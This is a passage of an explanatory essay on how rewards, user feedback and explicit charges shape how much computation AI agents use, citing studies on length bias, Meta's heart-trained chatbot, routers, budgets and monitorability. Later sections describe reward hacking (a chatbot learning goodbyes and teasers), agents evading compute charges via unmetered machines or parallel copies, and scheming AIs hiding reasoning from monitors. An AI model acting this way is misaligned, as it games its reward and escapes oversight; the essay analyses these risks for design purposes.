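Researchers have found several ways to correct for this. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* also covers work by Huang and colleagues, who removed the part of each score that length could explain. This raised the average result of 33 reward models by 3.11 points on RewardBench, a test of whether they pick the better answer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* instead rescales the rewards within each group of answers. With this method, Qwen3-8B's score on the chat test rose from 77.2 to 92.8, while its average answer grew by only seven tokens. The answers got longer early in training, then shrank once quality stopped improving, so most of the extra length in the standard method was probably padding.

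Corrections for length bias can also go wrong. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that some reward models trained to ignore length overcorrect for it. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with a reward model's score minus a penalty for every 100 tokens. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but it also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. The penalty caused these changes, since neither confidence nor accuracy changed without it.

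Lamparth and colleagues explain that a reward model responds to many features of a text, and that when a developer penalises one, training pushes the chatbot towards others that still raise the score. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it elsewhere. They recommend checking the newly trained model's answers for correctness and for changes in length, confidence and flattery.

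Even a perfect correction only stops the reward from favoring longer answers. A 300-token answer and a 3,000-token answer of equal quality then get the same reward, so the reward still doesn't account for the compute the extra tokens use. Qwen3-8B's answers ended up near their original length, and there is no reason to think that this was the best length given the compute each token takes.

### Learning from hearts

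People who use a live service do wait for their answers, so their reactions could carry information that annotators' choices lack. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot at Meta on such reactions. They wanted a signal that was plentiful, easy to interpret and related to long-term satisfaction, and chose the heart that users of Meta AI can attach to a message. Only about 0.1 per cent of messages get one. But new users whose first-day feedback ratio for hearts was 10 percentage points higher had 8 per cent higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up, the figure was 5 per cent.

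They trained a reward model on a million examples, a tenth of them with hearts, to predict from the text of a conversation whether an answer would get a heart. Then they used it to train a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters, along with two other reward models for helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3. They compared three weights for hearts, and tested each version on at least a million prompts from real users:

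| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and started saying goodbye. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

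Delay could hardly have influenced this training. The reward model's input was only text, with no record of how long the user had waited. Delay could still have affected its scores indirectly, if users gave fewer hearts to long answers because those took longer to arrive. But Han and colleagues had made sure that the scores were only weakly related to length, so that the chatbot couldn't get more hearts simply by changing the length of its answers. This precaution was sensible, but it also removed the only way users' impatience could have affected the reward.

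Users in the live tests had to wait for answers, so a much slower version might have received fewer hearts. But the three versions were the same size and their answers differed in length by no more than about 2 per cent, so users presumably waited about as long for each. Han and colleagues also suggest using the reward model to screen new chatbots before release, because its predictions for ten earlier versions correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Such a screen would pass a chatbot that wrote the same text at half the speed.

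A developer could add waiting time to the reward model's inputs. Training would then need a waiting time for every answer it generated, but the time an answer takes on a training cluster differs from the time a user would wait on a busy service. The developer could calculate the waiting time from the number of tokens, as *MemPilot* does. Hearts would still be a poor signal, because people give them mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, which provide little evidence of how long a model should work on a difficult program or proof. Han and colleagues mention another possible signal, whether the user continues the conversation, and delay does affect that.

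### A router between quick and slow models

A router selects which of several models answers a request, so it controls how much computation the request gets. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to choose between a quick model and a slower reasoning model. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5*, the company continuously trained the router on "real signals, including when users switch models, preference rates for responses, and measured correctness". The *GPT-5 system card* gives the same list.

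Switching is the most informative of these signals about delay. Someone who switches from the slow model to the fast one probably thinks the wait wasn't worthwhile, and someone who switches the other way probably wants a better answer. But a subscriber on a flat fee has no reason to consider machine time when switching. Correctness favours whichever model is right more often, which is usually the one that computes more, and preference rates can have the same weaknesses as votes. How much computation such a router learns to use therefore depends on how its designers weight the signals.

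The router sent many more requests to reasoning models. Shortly after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the router had raised the use of these models from under 1 to 7 per cent among free users and from 7 to 24 per cent among Plus subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*). Many people disliked the new system, and Fortune (2025) reported that critics blamed the router. OpenAI soon let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes (The Decoder, *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*).

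On 11 December 2025, OpenAI removed automatic switching to reasoning for free users and for subscribers to Go, its cheapest plan. They now got the quick model unless they selected reasoning themselves. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) say the change was meant "to maximize choice". The Decoder, summarising a report by WIRED, cites an unnamed source who said the router had reduced the number of daily users, because reasoning models can take minutes to answer. In the same report, OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat. The Decoder adds that sending more requests to reasoning models was expensive for OpenAI, so the decision may have had several motives.

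If WIRED's source was right, the router's training missed an effect the company cared about. Suppose someone waits three minutes, gets a correct answer, prefers it to the quick model's and doesn't come back the next day. All the feedback on that answer favours the slow model, and the lost visit appears only in the daily total.

OpenAI then shortened reasoning for people who had chosen to use it. On 10 January 2026 it lowered two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 Thinking because, according to the release notes, "we observed users prefer faster responses". It made another small cut to the standard setting in February after further testing. These cuts are good evidence that users' impatience can limit computation. But OpenAI made them by changing a setting after seeing experimental results, not by training a model on a reward and letting it learn how long to think. The company describes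 the experiments as a search for the best balance between answer quality and response speed. It leaves out the cost of the machines, which shorter reasoning would also reduce.

### How many conversations would it take?

Whether users continue the conversation is the most promising signal of impatience, but it is weak. On compar:IA, 23.1 per cent of visitors asked a second question, and doubling the wait lowered that by about 1.3 percentage points. In 1,000 conversations, that means 218 second questions instead of 231. Chance typically moves the count by about 13 in either direction, so 1,000 conversations are too few to show the difference reliably.

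A standard formula gives the number of conversations needed in each of two groups, one with the normal wait and one with the longer wait:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people who continue in each group. The factor 7.85 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm when there is none. With p₁ = 0.231 and p₂ = 0.218, n is about 16,000. If every doubling of the wait has the same effect, other comparisons need these numbers:

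| Change in the wait | Signal | Needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Four times as long | Second question | 4,000 conversations |
| Twice as long | Second question | 16,000 conversations |
| 10 per cent longer | Second question | 870,000 conversations |
| Twice as long | Heart | 5 million answers |

The last row assumes that doubling the wait reduces hearts by about 6 per cent, the same proportion by which it reduces second questions. Han and colleagues' tests were too small to detect a change of that size. With a million prompts for each version, the margin of error around their 9.7 per cent gain stretched from less than 1 per cent to nearly 19 per cent.

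A preference for length can be detected much sooner. If an answer with twice as much text wins 60 per cent of votes instead of 50, as on compar:IA, about 200 votes are enough to detect the preference by the same standard. A developer who collected both votes and follow-up questions would have strong evidence for longer answers well before finding any evidence against longer waits.

A service with millions of users can easily collect the 32,000 conversations needed to measure the average effect of a longer wait. But an agent that chooses how long to think about each question needs separate estimates for different kinds of question. Estimating the effect for 100 kinds would take 3.2 million conversations, and many more if the agent also had to compare small differences in waiting time.

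Training can adjust the agent slightly after each batch of conversations and let the errors average out, without waiting for statistical significance. Even so, getting just the direction of the effect right five times out of six takes about 2,000 conversations in each group. All these figures also assume that users are assigned longer waits at random, but in ordinary use the people who wait longer are often those with harder questions.

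### Making the wait feel shorter

With enough data, training could pick up the effect of delay. But if patient users give more reward, the agent could learn to make users more patient instead of computing less. In the earlier model, making the wait feel half as long halves the share of the delay cost that reaches the reward. The agent then computes twice as long, so the total penalty for waiting stays the same, and the reward rises by as much as the extra computation adds to the answer's value.

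The earlier experiments with "thinking" messages and streamed text suggest that such an agent might learn to begin with a few obvious sentences to keep the reader busy, or to describe its work so that it seems to take more effort.

Designers already manage waits deliberately. According to OpenAI, since October 2026 GPT-6 has been able to start answering in ChatGPT while it continues to think or use tools, and ChatGPT's voice mode has used a wider range of short phrases to tell people when it is searching. Someone who reads the first findings while the model looks for more loses less time, so w itself falls and more computation may be justified. A reassuring phrase might make a wait more pleasant, or it might only make people misjudge how long it lasted.

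Even a real reduction in the cost of waiting makes the user's reactions a worse guide to the total cost. In the example of a person waiting for 64 parallel copies, waiting cost $30 an hour and the machines cost $6.40, so an agent guided by the user computed 1.21 times the best amount. If starting the answer earlier halves the cost of waiting to $15, the agent computes 1.43 times the best amount, because the machines still cost $6.40 and now make up a larger share of the total.

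A model rewarded for follow-up questions could also learn to tease its readers, just as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye because users reacted to goodbyes with hearts. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record a March 2026 update that reduced "teaser-style phrasing" in GPT-5.3 Instant, such as "You'll never believe…". The notes don't give a cause for the phrasing, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI had rewarded the model for keeping people talking.

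### Putting a number on the wait

A designer who wants to rely on users' impatience can avoid much of this by measuring it separately from training. The service adds a random delay to some people's answers and compares their behavior with everyone else's to estimate how much they mind each second of waiting. The designer then subtracts that amount from the agent's reward for every second of measured time. The agent can no longer gain by making a wait feel shorter, because reassuring messages change neither the measured time nor the penalty per second. It also gets a clear, consistent signal after every answer, instead of having to learn from a small change in how often people continue.

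Google and Intercom have run experiments with added delays, so the method is practical for a large service. With a longer delay, the experiment needs fewer people, as the table shows, but it gives each of them worse service. The designer should also try several delays, because most of the loss on compar:IA came in the longest fifth of waits, and a constant penalty per second would not capture that.

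Turning the result into money is harder. Visitors to compar:IA typically waited 26 seconds for the slower of their two answers. Suppose that doubling this wait means 1.3 fewer conversations in every 100 reach a second question, and that each lost question is worth 10 cents, an invented figure. The extra 26 seconds then cost 0.13 cents per conversation, or 18 cents per hour of waiting. Each lost question would have to be worth nearly $17 to reach the $30 an hour used in earlier examples.

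The gap is so large because lost questions measure only part of the harm. People who continue after a slow answer have waited just as long as those who leave, but the count omits their lost time. Chen and colleagues suggest linking follow-up questions to whether people complete their tasks. This would show what the lost questions were worth, but it would still omit the time of those who stayed. A designer could instead offer a faster answer at a higher price and see who accepts. If people pay the bill themselves, their choices would reflect everything they dislike about waiting.

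The price would need updating when the service changes. For example, an estimate made before GPT-6 could begin its answers early might be too high afterwards. The price would also cover only the cost to users, so the operator would have to use its own accounts to add the cost of running the machines.

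## What can go wrong with an explicit charge for computation?

A designer who knows what waiting and machine time cost must also estimate what a correct answer is worth. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the charge per token should be the cost of a token divided by the worth of a correct answer. At $20 per million tokens, a thousand tokens cost 2 cents, so the charge for them should be 0.02 if a correct answer is worth a dollar and 0.2 if it is worth 10 cents. The designer can misjudge the cost of a token or the worth of a correct answer, and both can change after training.

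The value of an answer is usually harder to determine than the cost of a token. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of agents on office work, gives every task an estimated market price, using the task's explicit price if it has one and otherwise the average of three experts' independent estimates. This shows that a finished job can be priced, but a charge for computation depends on the value of a slightly better chance of getting the job right, which can be a very different amount.

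### A price that goes out of date

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with records of how many tokens models used on three benchmarks. It estimates that the price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. The factor was about 5 for graduate-level science questions and nearly 12 for competition mathematics. It was also about 5 for software repairs, but that estimate rests on so few models that the data are consistent with no fall.

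Meanwhile, the cost of running the best available model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends are possible because the best models use far more computation to gain their last few points. If computation becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much of it, the better score costs 10 times as much.

If the cost of computation changed this fast, a fixed charge would soon be badly wrong. Suppose that machine time is the only cost of a background task and that answers improve with the logarithm of computation, as in the earlier model. After a fivefold fall in cost, an agent with the old charge would do a fifth of the best amount of computation, and the loss would be 81 per cent of the best answer's full cost. Updating the charge every three months would keep it at no more than 1.5 times the true cost and the loss below about 7 per cent.

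A charge for computation applies to the tokens of one particular model, and their price is much steadier than the price of a given level of capability. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) followed posted prices from January 2025 to July 2026 and found that the price of a given model's tokens fell by only about 7 per cent a year. Adjusted for capability, tokens became about 40 per cent cheaper a year, with a margin of error from 10 to 59 per cent. All of the adjusted decline came from new models that offered more capability at similar prices, and the adjusted price did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu's data don't establish any decline in the quality-adjusted price of a completed task. Zhu also reviews estimates that follow the cheapest model at a fixed level of performance, and these range from a fivefold to a 900-fold fall in price a year.

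A designer can therefore mostly keep the same charge until the model is replaced, when the new model will need training anyway. The danger is carrying the old charge over to the new model. A machine charge set for Claude Opus 5.5 would be 40 times too high for the much cheaper Haiku 5.5.

User feedback includes no price for machine time, so there is none to go out of date. But omitting the price is equivalent to setting it at zero, and that error grows as the best models become more expensive to run.

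### Letting a budget set the price

A designer who can't name a price can choose a budget and let training find the price that meets it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, reward a language model like this:

reward = r − λ × max(L/B − 1, 0)

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length in tokens, B is the budget and λ is the price. After each batch of answers, training adjusts the price, where η is a small step size:

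new λ = λ + η × (average L/B − 1)

The penalty weight λ rises while the average answer is over budget and falls while it is under, reaching zero if the model stays within budget. Because the limit applies to the average, the model can still write long answers to hard problems. Liu and colleagues found that penalizing every token could drive the model to give extremely short answers, so they penalize only tokens beyond the budget B. They also cap λ so that a long correct answer never scores below a short wrong one. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and a maximum length of 4,000, the cap is 1, and the longest correct answer scores 0.

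Li, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *LEASH*, compared a similar method with a constant price. They tested two models on four mathematics competitions, with these changes in accuracy from the original model, in percentage points:

| Model and target length | Constant price | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, 4,000 tokens | −1.6 (6,635 tokens) | +0.8 (5,873 tokens) |
| 4 billion parameters, 12,000 tokens | −2.1 (15,953 tokens) | −1.0 (14,428 tokens) |
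| 4 billion parameters, 8,000 tokens | −5.7 (12,072 tokens) | −5.5 (12,042 tokens) |

The adjusted penalty gave shorter and more accurate answers than the constant one in the first two comparisons. In the third it made almost no difference, perhaps because the constant penalty happened to be about right for that target.

A budget doesn't determine whether losing 5.5 points of accuracy was worth using 38 per cent fewer tokens, but the designer can use λ to work out the exchange rate it implies between accuracy and tokens. Li and colleagues' rewards run from −1 to 1, so a penalty of 0.2 for each 8,000 tokens over the target treats those tokens as worth a tenth of the difference between a wrong answer and a right one. At $20 per million tokens, they cost 16 cents, which implies that a right answer is worth $1.60 more than a wrong one. An operator who thinks the difference is worth more should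 raise the budget.

*Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead sets a minimum performance and shortens the reasoning as long as the model stays above it. This suits a designer who knows how accurate the system has to be. But the last percentage point of accuracy needed to reach the minimum might take half the tokens.

### Computation that the meter misses

Training rewards anything that lowers the charge, including moving work to where the designer doesn't count it. Even a count of every token can mislead, because tokens differ in cost. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) gives this breakdown for programming agents at their lowest level of thinking effort, at the list prices of the model Kimi K3:

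| | Share of tokens | Share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| New input | 6.6% | 19.6% |
| Stored input | 89.9% | 26.8% |
| Output | 3.6% | 53.6% |

Writing an output token costs about 50 times as much as rereading a stored one. Under a flat charge per token, an agent would gain by writing one extra token to avoid rereading ten stored ones, although the extra token costs the operator five times as much as the rereading. If the designer charged only for output, the agent could read without penalty, although reading makes up almost half the bill.

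A charge for tokens misses computation that produces none. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) describes a technique called recurrent depth, in which a network passes its intermediate results through the same layers again before writing the next token, so part of the model's reasoning never appears as text. Fortune's account does not suggest that a charge for tokens led to this design. But if a model could vary how often it repeated its layers and were charged only for tokens, its objective would favor repeating more and writing less.

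An agent can also delegate work by starting a subagent, calling another company's model, writing a program to do the search, or asking the user a long series of questions. The charge should clearly cover a copy of the agent running on another server, but not all the thinking that people later do because of the agent's work. It is hard to write a rule that separates the two.

The best remedy is to base the charge on the operator's bill, with stored text, subagents and outside tools priced separately. *ToolOrchestra*'s dollar penalties already work partly this way. The agent can then lower the charge only by saving the operator money or by shifting work to people or services that don't bill for it, such as a colleague who reviews its work or a free website. Relying on users' impatience makes evasion easier, because an agent can avoid a time penalty by running more copies of itself in parallel,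 and the operator has no itemised record showing the extra computation.

### Would a charge make an agent milder?

Some people hope that a charge for computation would limit the effects of a badly specified objective, as well as save hardware. Designers rarely specify exactly what they want, and an agent that searches hard enough tends to find options that score well only because of a mistake in the specification. The charge gives the agent a reason to settle for a less extreme option.

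A simple model shows how. An agent examines options one at a time, at a cost of c each, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If its best option so far scores u, the next one has a chance of 1 − u of being better, and would then be better by (1 − u)/2 on average. The expected gain is (1 − u)²/2, so the agent should stop once this is less than c:

u > 1 − √(2c)

If the charge c is 0.02, the agent takes the first option that scores above 0.8, after examining five on average. If c is 0.0002, it keeps searching until an option scores above 0.98, which takes 50 on average. Suppose that the top thousandth of options score well only by exploiting a mistake. The agent ends up with one of these 0.5 per cent of the time at the higher charge and 5 per cent of the time at the lower one. With no charge, it always ends up with one. The agent is maximising its objective in every case, but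 the objective now includes the charge for searching.

One of the agent's options may be to evade the charge. An agent that moved its thinking to an unmetered computer could search without being charged, so this option would score very well. The charge gives some protection against this, because an agent that accepts the first good option will usually stop before it finds this one. But the protection has to work every time. If each decision carries a 0.5 per cent chance of escape, the probability that the agent has escaped is 39 per cent after 100 decisions and 92 per cent after 500. After escaping, the agent goes back to searching without restraint. Even a partial escape lowers the charge, which leads to more searching and makes further escapes more likely, so the agent's behaviour could change abruptly.

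The model also assumes that the agent comes across options in random order. A skilled agent may think of the highest-scoring option first, and a charge for further search would not stop it from choosing that option. A charge on all computation also favours plans that are simple to carry out, and these can be drastic. To make an agent noticeably milder, the designer might have to charge far more than computation costs and accept worse results on ordinary work. Mildness is therefore a weak reason for adding a cost term. Impatient users would have a similar effect, but only while they were waiting.

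### When errors are expensive

A single charge can discourage an agent from checking its work where a mistake would be disastrous. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 requests. In 999 of them it has to format a list, and an error costs the user a dollar. In the other it has to make a payment, and an error costs $1,000. The agent makes an error 2 per cent of the time, or 0.5 per cent if it spends 5 cents' worth of computation on a check. The expected costs are:

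| What the agent does | Errors | Checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never checks | $39.98 | $0 | $39.98 |
| Checks everything | $10.00 | $50.00 | $60.00 |
| Checks only the payment | $24.98 | $0.05 | $25.03 |

If every right answer earns the same reward, the agent can't learn the third policy. A check costs 5 cents and makes a right answer 1.5 percentage points more likely, so the agent never checks if the designer values a right answer at less than $3.33, and always checks if the value is higher. If the reward instead subtracts the actual cost of each error, a check is worth 1.5 cents on a list and $15 on the payment. The agent then checks only the payment, even though the charge hasn't changed, so the fault that the charge exposed was in the reward for accuracy.

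Adjusting the charge for a task's difficulty doesn't make it reflect how much a mistake could lose. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* describes penalties that are more lenient on long answers, to leave room for difficult questions. But suppose an agent has to make a payment of a thousand dollars, and gets such payments right 98 per cent of the time. A penalty that rises with the solve rate would apply almost in full. Market prices for tasks don't help much either, since a clerk might earn a dollar for making the same payment.

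The objection still partly holds when nobody can tell the agent how much an error would cost. If an error in the payment cost $10,000 and the agent couldn't distinguish payments from lists, checking everything would cost about $105 in total and never checking would cost about $220. An agent with no charge for computation would check everything, so it would do better here than an agent with an accurate charge whose reward understated the damage.

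User feedback can also understate the cost of errors. The lowest rating is one star whether an error cost the user a dollar or a thousand, and users may give their rating before they discover the error. They notice the delay immediately when the agent checks its work. If an explicit figure for the cost of an error proves too low, an operator can raise it, but ratings contain no such figure.

### Reasoning that an overseer can read

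A charge for computation might also affect which goals an AI acquires. Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* considers whether training could produce a "schemer", an AI that behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A schemer has to do reasoning that an honest system doesn't. It must work out that behaving well serves its hidden goal, and keep checking whether the time has come to act on that goal. If it also sabotages its overseers' work in the meantime, it must avoid getting caught. Training that favours less computation should therefore favour systems that don't scheme.

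Carlsmith roughly estimates the size of this effect. In a network that can perform at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input, deciding to play along might take ten, or about 0.1 per cent of the computation. A schemer may have a simpler goal, but he estimates that this saves at most 0.0001 per cent of the network's parameters. He concludes that the extra reasoning probably matters more than the simpler goal, but that both "could easily be in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training. He also notes that a network could do some of this reasoning in parallel or remember its conclusion.

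An ordinary length penalty would add very little pressure. If a model loses a tenth of the reward for a right answer when it uses 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.1 per cent of that penalty is a ten-thousandth of the reward. The steps in Carlsmith's estimate also take place inside the network, so a per-token penalty doesn't count them. Designers could apply more pressure with tighter time limits or with more elaborate traps, which take more thought to detect. Carlsmith warns that such measures could make models less competitive, and that some are close to using less capable models.

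A charge on written reasoning could also make a scheming model harder to catch. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports tests of how well a monitor, usually another model, can detect deception, cheating and similar behavior. Monitors did much better when they could read a model's reasoning than when they saw only its actions and answers, and longer reasoning was "typically more monitorable", according to *Monitoring Monitorability*, the research paper on these tests. OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the reasons training might make models harder to monitor. It found little overall decline in monitorability in two large training runs, but on some tasks that needed little reasoning, the reasoning got shorter and monitoring became less reliable.

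OpenAI also found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is much easier to monitor. Choosing the smaller model means using more computation or accepting slightly lower ability, which OpenAI calls a "monitorability tax". A designer who charged for computation and gave no credit for readable reasoning would push the system towards the larger model, which is harder to monitor.

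OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes keeping reasoning open to monitoring as a core goal of its research. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is substantially harder to monitor than GPT-5.6's. This does not show that a length penalty made the reasoning harder to monitor.

A designer can treat readable reasoning as a benefit to people outside the exchange and subtract its value from the charge. If a thousand tokens cost 2 cents and are worth half a cent to overseers, the charge should be 1.5 cents. The credit should apply only to reasoning the model actually uses, since padding gives overseers no useful information. The charge should also cover computation inside the network, so that moving reasoning out of sight brings no advantage. Alternatively, the designer can let the model reason briefly and question it afterwards if something looks suspicious. In OpenAI's preliminary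 tests, such questions made monitoring more reliable, especially for models that had reasoned little at first, and they use extra computation only when someone asks them.

Even if the reward leaves out computation, users who dislike waiting still create pressure towards shorter reasoning. OpenAI cut ChatGPT's thinking time because of users' preferences, and those users had no reason to consider what a monitor might miss if its reasoning was shorter.
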